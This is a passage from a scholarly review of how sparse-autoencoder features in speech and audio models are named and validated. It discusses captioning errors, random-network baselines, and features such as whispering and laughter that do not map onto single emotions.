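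Captions can also miss what a feature does. Aparin and colleagues joined the moments when a feature was active, cut them into two-second pieces and had a captioning model describe them. Some of the resulting names, such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", were not among the dataset's labels. But the model described a feature that responded to the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking". It had been trained mainly on music and everyday sounds, and it lacked words for the details of speech. A captioning model trained on emotional speech might instead read too much into a feature, naming it "fear" when it responds only to a high, tense voice.

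High scores for automatic names don't show that the network learned the features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on text models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting feature names scored about as well as those from trained models. Faisal and colleagues compared their method with random clips and raw neurons, but not with features from an untrained Qwen2-Audio.

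### Features that cut across emotion words

Aparin and colleagues provide the clearest examples. They searched for features that single out one label, and they report features for whispering, laughter, sighing and sneezing but mention none for anger or sadness. The best feature for whispering, in HuBERT's fourth layer, had an F1 score of .6, so it missed some whispers or responded to other sounds. People whisper when they are afraid, affectionate or furious, and they laugh from amusement, nerves or contempt, so features like these don't correspond to any single emotion. These features resemble the sound types that Anikin and colleagues' listeners used to group real vocalisations.

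Du and colleagues selected a similar feature as emotion-related. Amplifying it raised average pitch by 23 hertz and energy by about 16%, and made the sound brighter, but hardly changed duration. "Raised voice" describes these effects at least as well as an emotion word does. They conclude that emotional speech arises from several features that each affect the sound differently.

Human categories affect which of these features researchers can identify. Aparin and colleagues could find a feature for laughter only because their test clips included a label for it, and features without a matching label remain unnamed. A fairer search would choose features for their stability across training runs, before anyone consults a label. Listeners could then hear clips from the whole range of each feature's activation and describe in their own words how the clips differ. Other listeners could use those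 descriptions to predict how strongly the feature responds to new clips. The emotion label would be justified if "angry" gave better predictions than "loud and harsh".
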